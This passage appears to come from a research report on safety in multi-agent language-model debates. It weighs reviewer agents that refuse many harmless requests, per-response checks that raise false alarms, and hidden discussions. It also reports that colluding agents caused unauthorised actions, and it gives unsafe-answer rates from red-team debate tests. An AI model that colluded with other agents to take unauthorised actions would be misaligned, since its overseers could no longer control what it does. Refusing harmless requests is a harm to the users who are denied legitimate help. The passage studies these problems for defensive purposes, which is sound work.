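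A reviewer has to be accurate on harmless answers because most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its debates answer 20 of the harmful ones. A reviewer as accurate as the three LLaMA-2-13B agents in AutoDefense would stop about 17 of those 20 answers and also refuse about 670 harmless requests. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but the number of harmful answers stopped for each harmless request refused depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

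Checking every response would stop a harmful draft before other agents could read it, which a reviewer at the end can't do. But each check could also raise a false alarm. If each of nine checks wrongly flagged 6.76% of harmless responses, independently of the others, 47% of harmless debates would have at least one response flagged. The real share would be lower because false alarms on the same topic tend to occur together. The system could make false alarms less disruptive by removing the flagged response and letting the debate continue.

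Hiding the discussion causes no extra refusals, and it keeps users from seeing responses worse than the final answer. For Multi-Persona on plain requests, the worst response and the final answer differed by more than a point on the five-point scale that Qi and colleagues used. However, hiding the discussion does not make the final answer safer, and it removes an explanation that users may find helpful on harmless questions.

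Stronger models seem harder to manipulate. When Liu and colleagues had three of five agents collude, unauthorised actions occurred in 49% of question-answering tasks with GPT-4o, 12% with GPT-5 and 7% with GPT-6 Astra. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily refuse more harmful requests. The full DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of HarmBench requests in the first round of its RedDebate test, while the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B, answering alone, did so for 21.9%.
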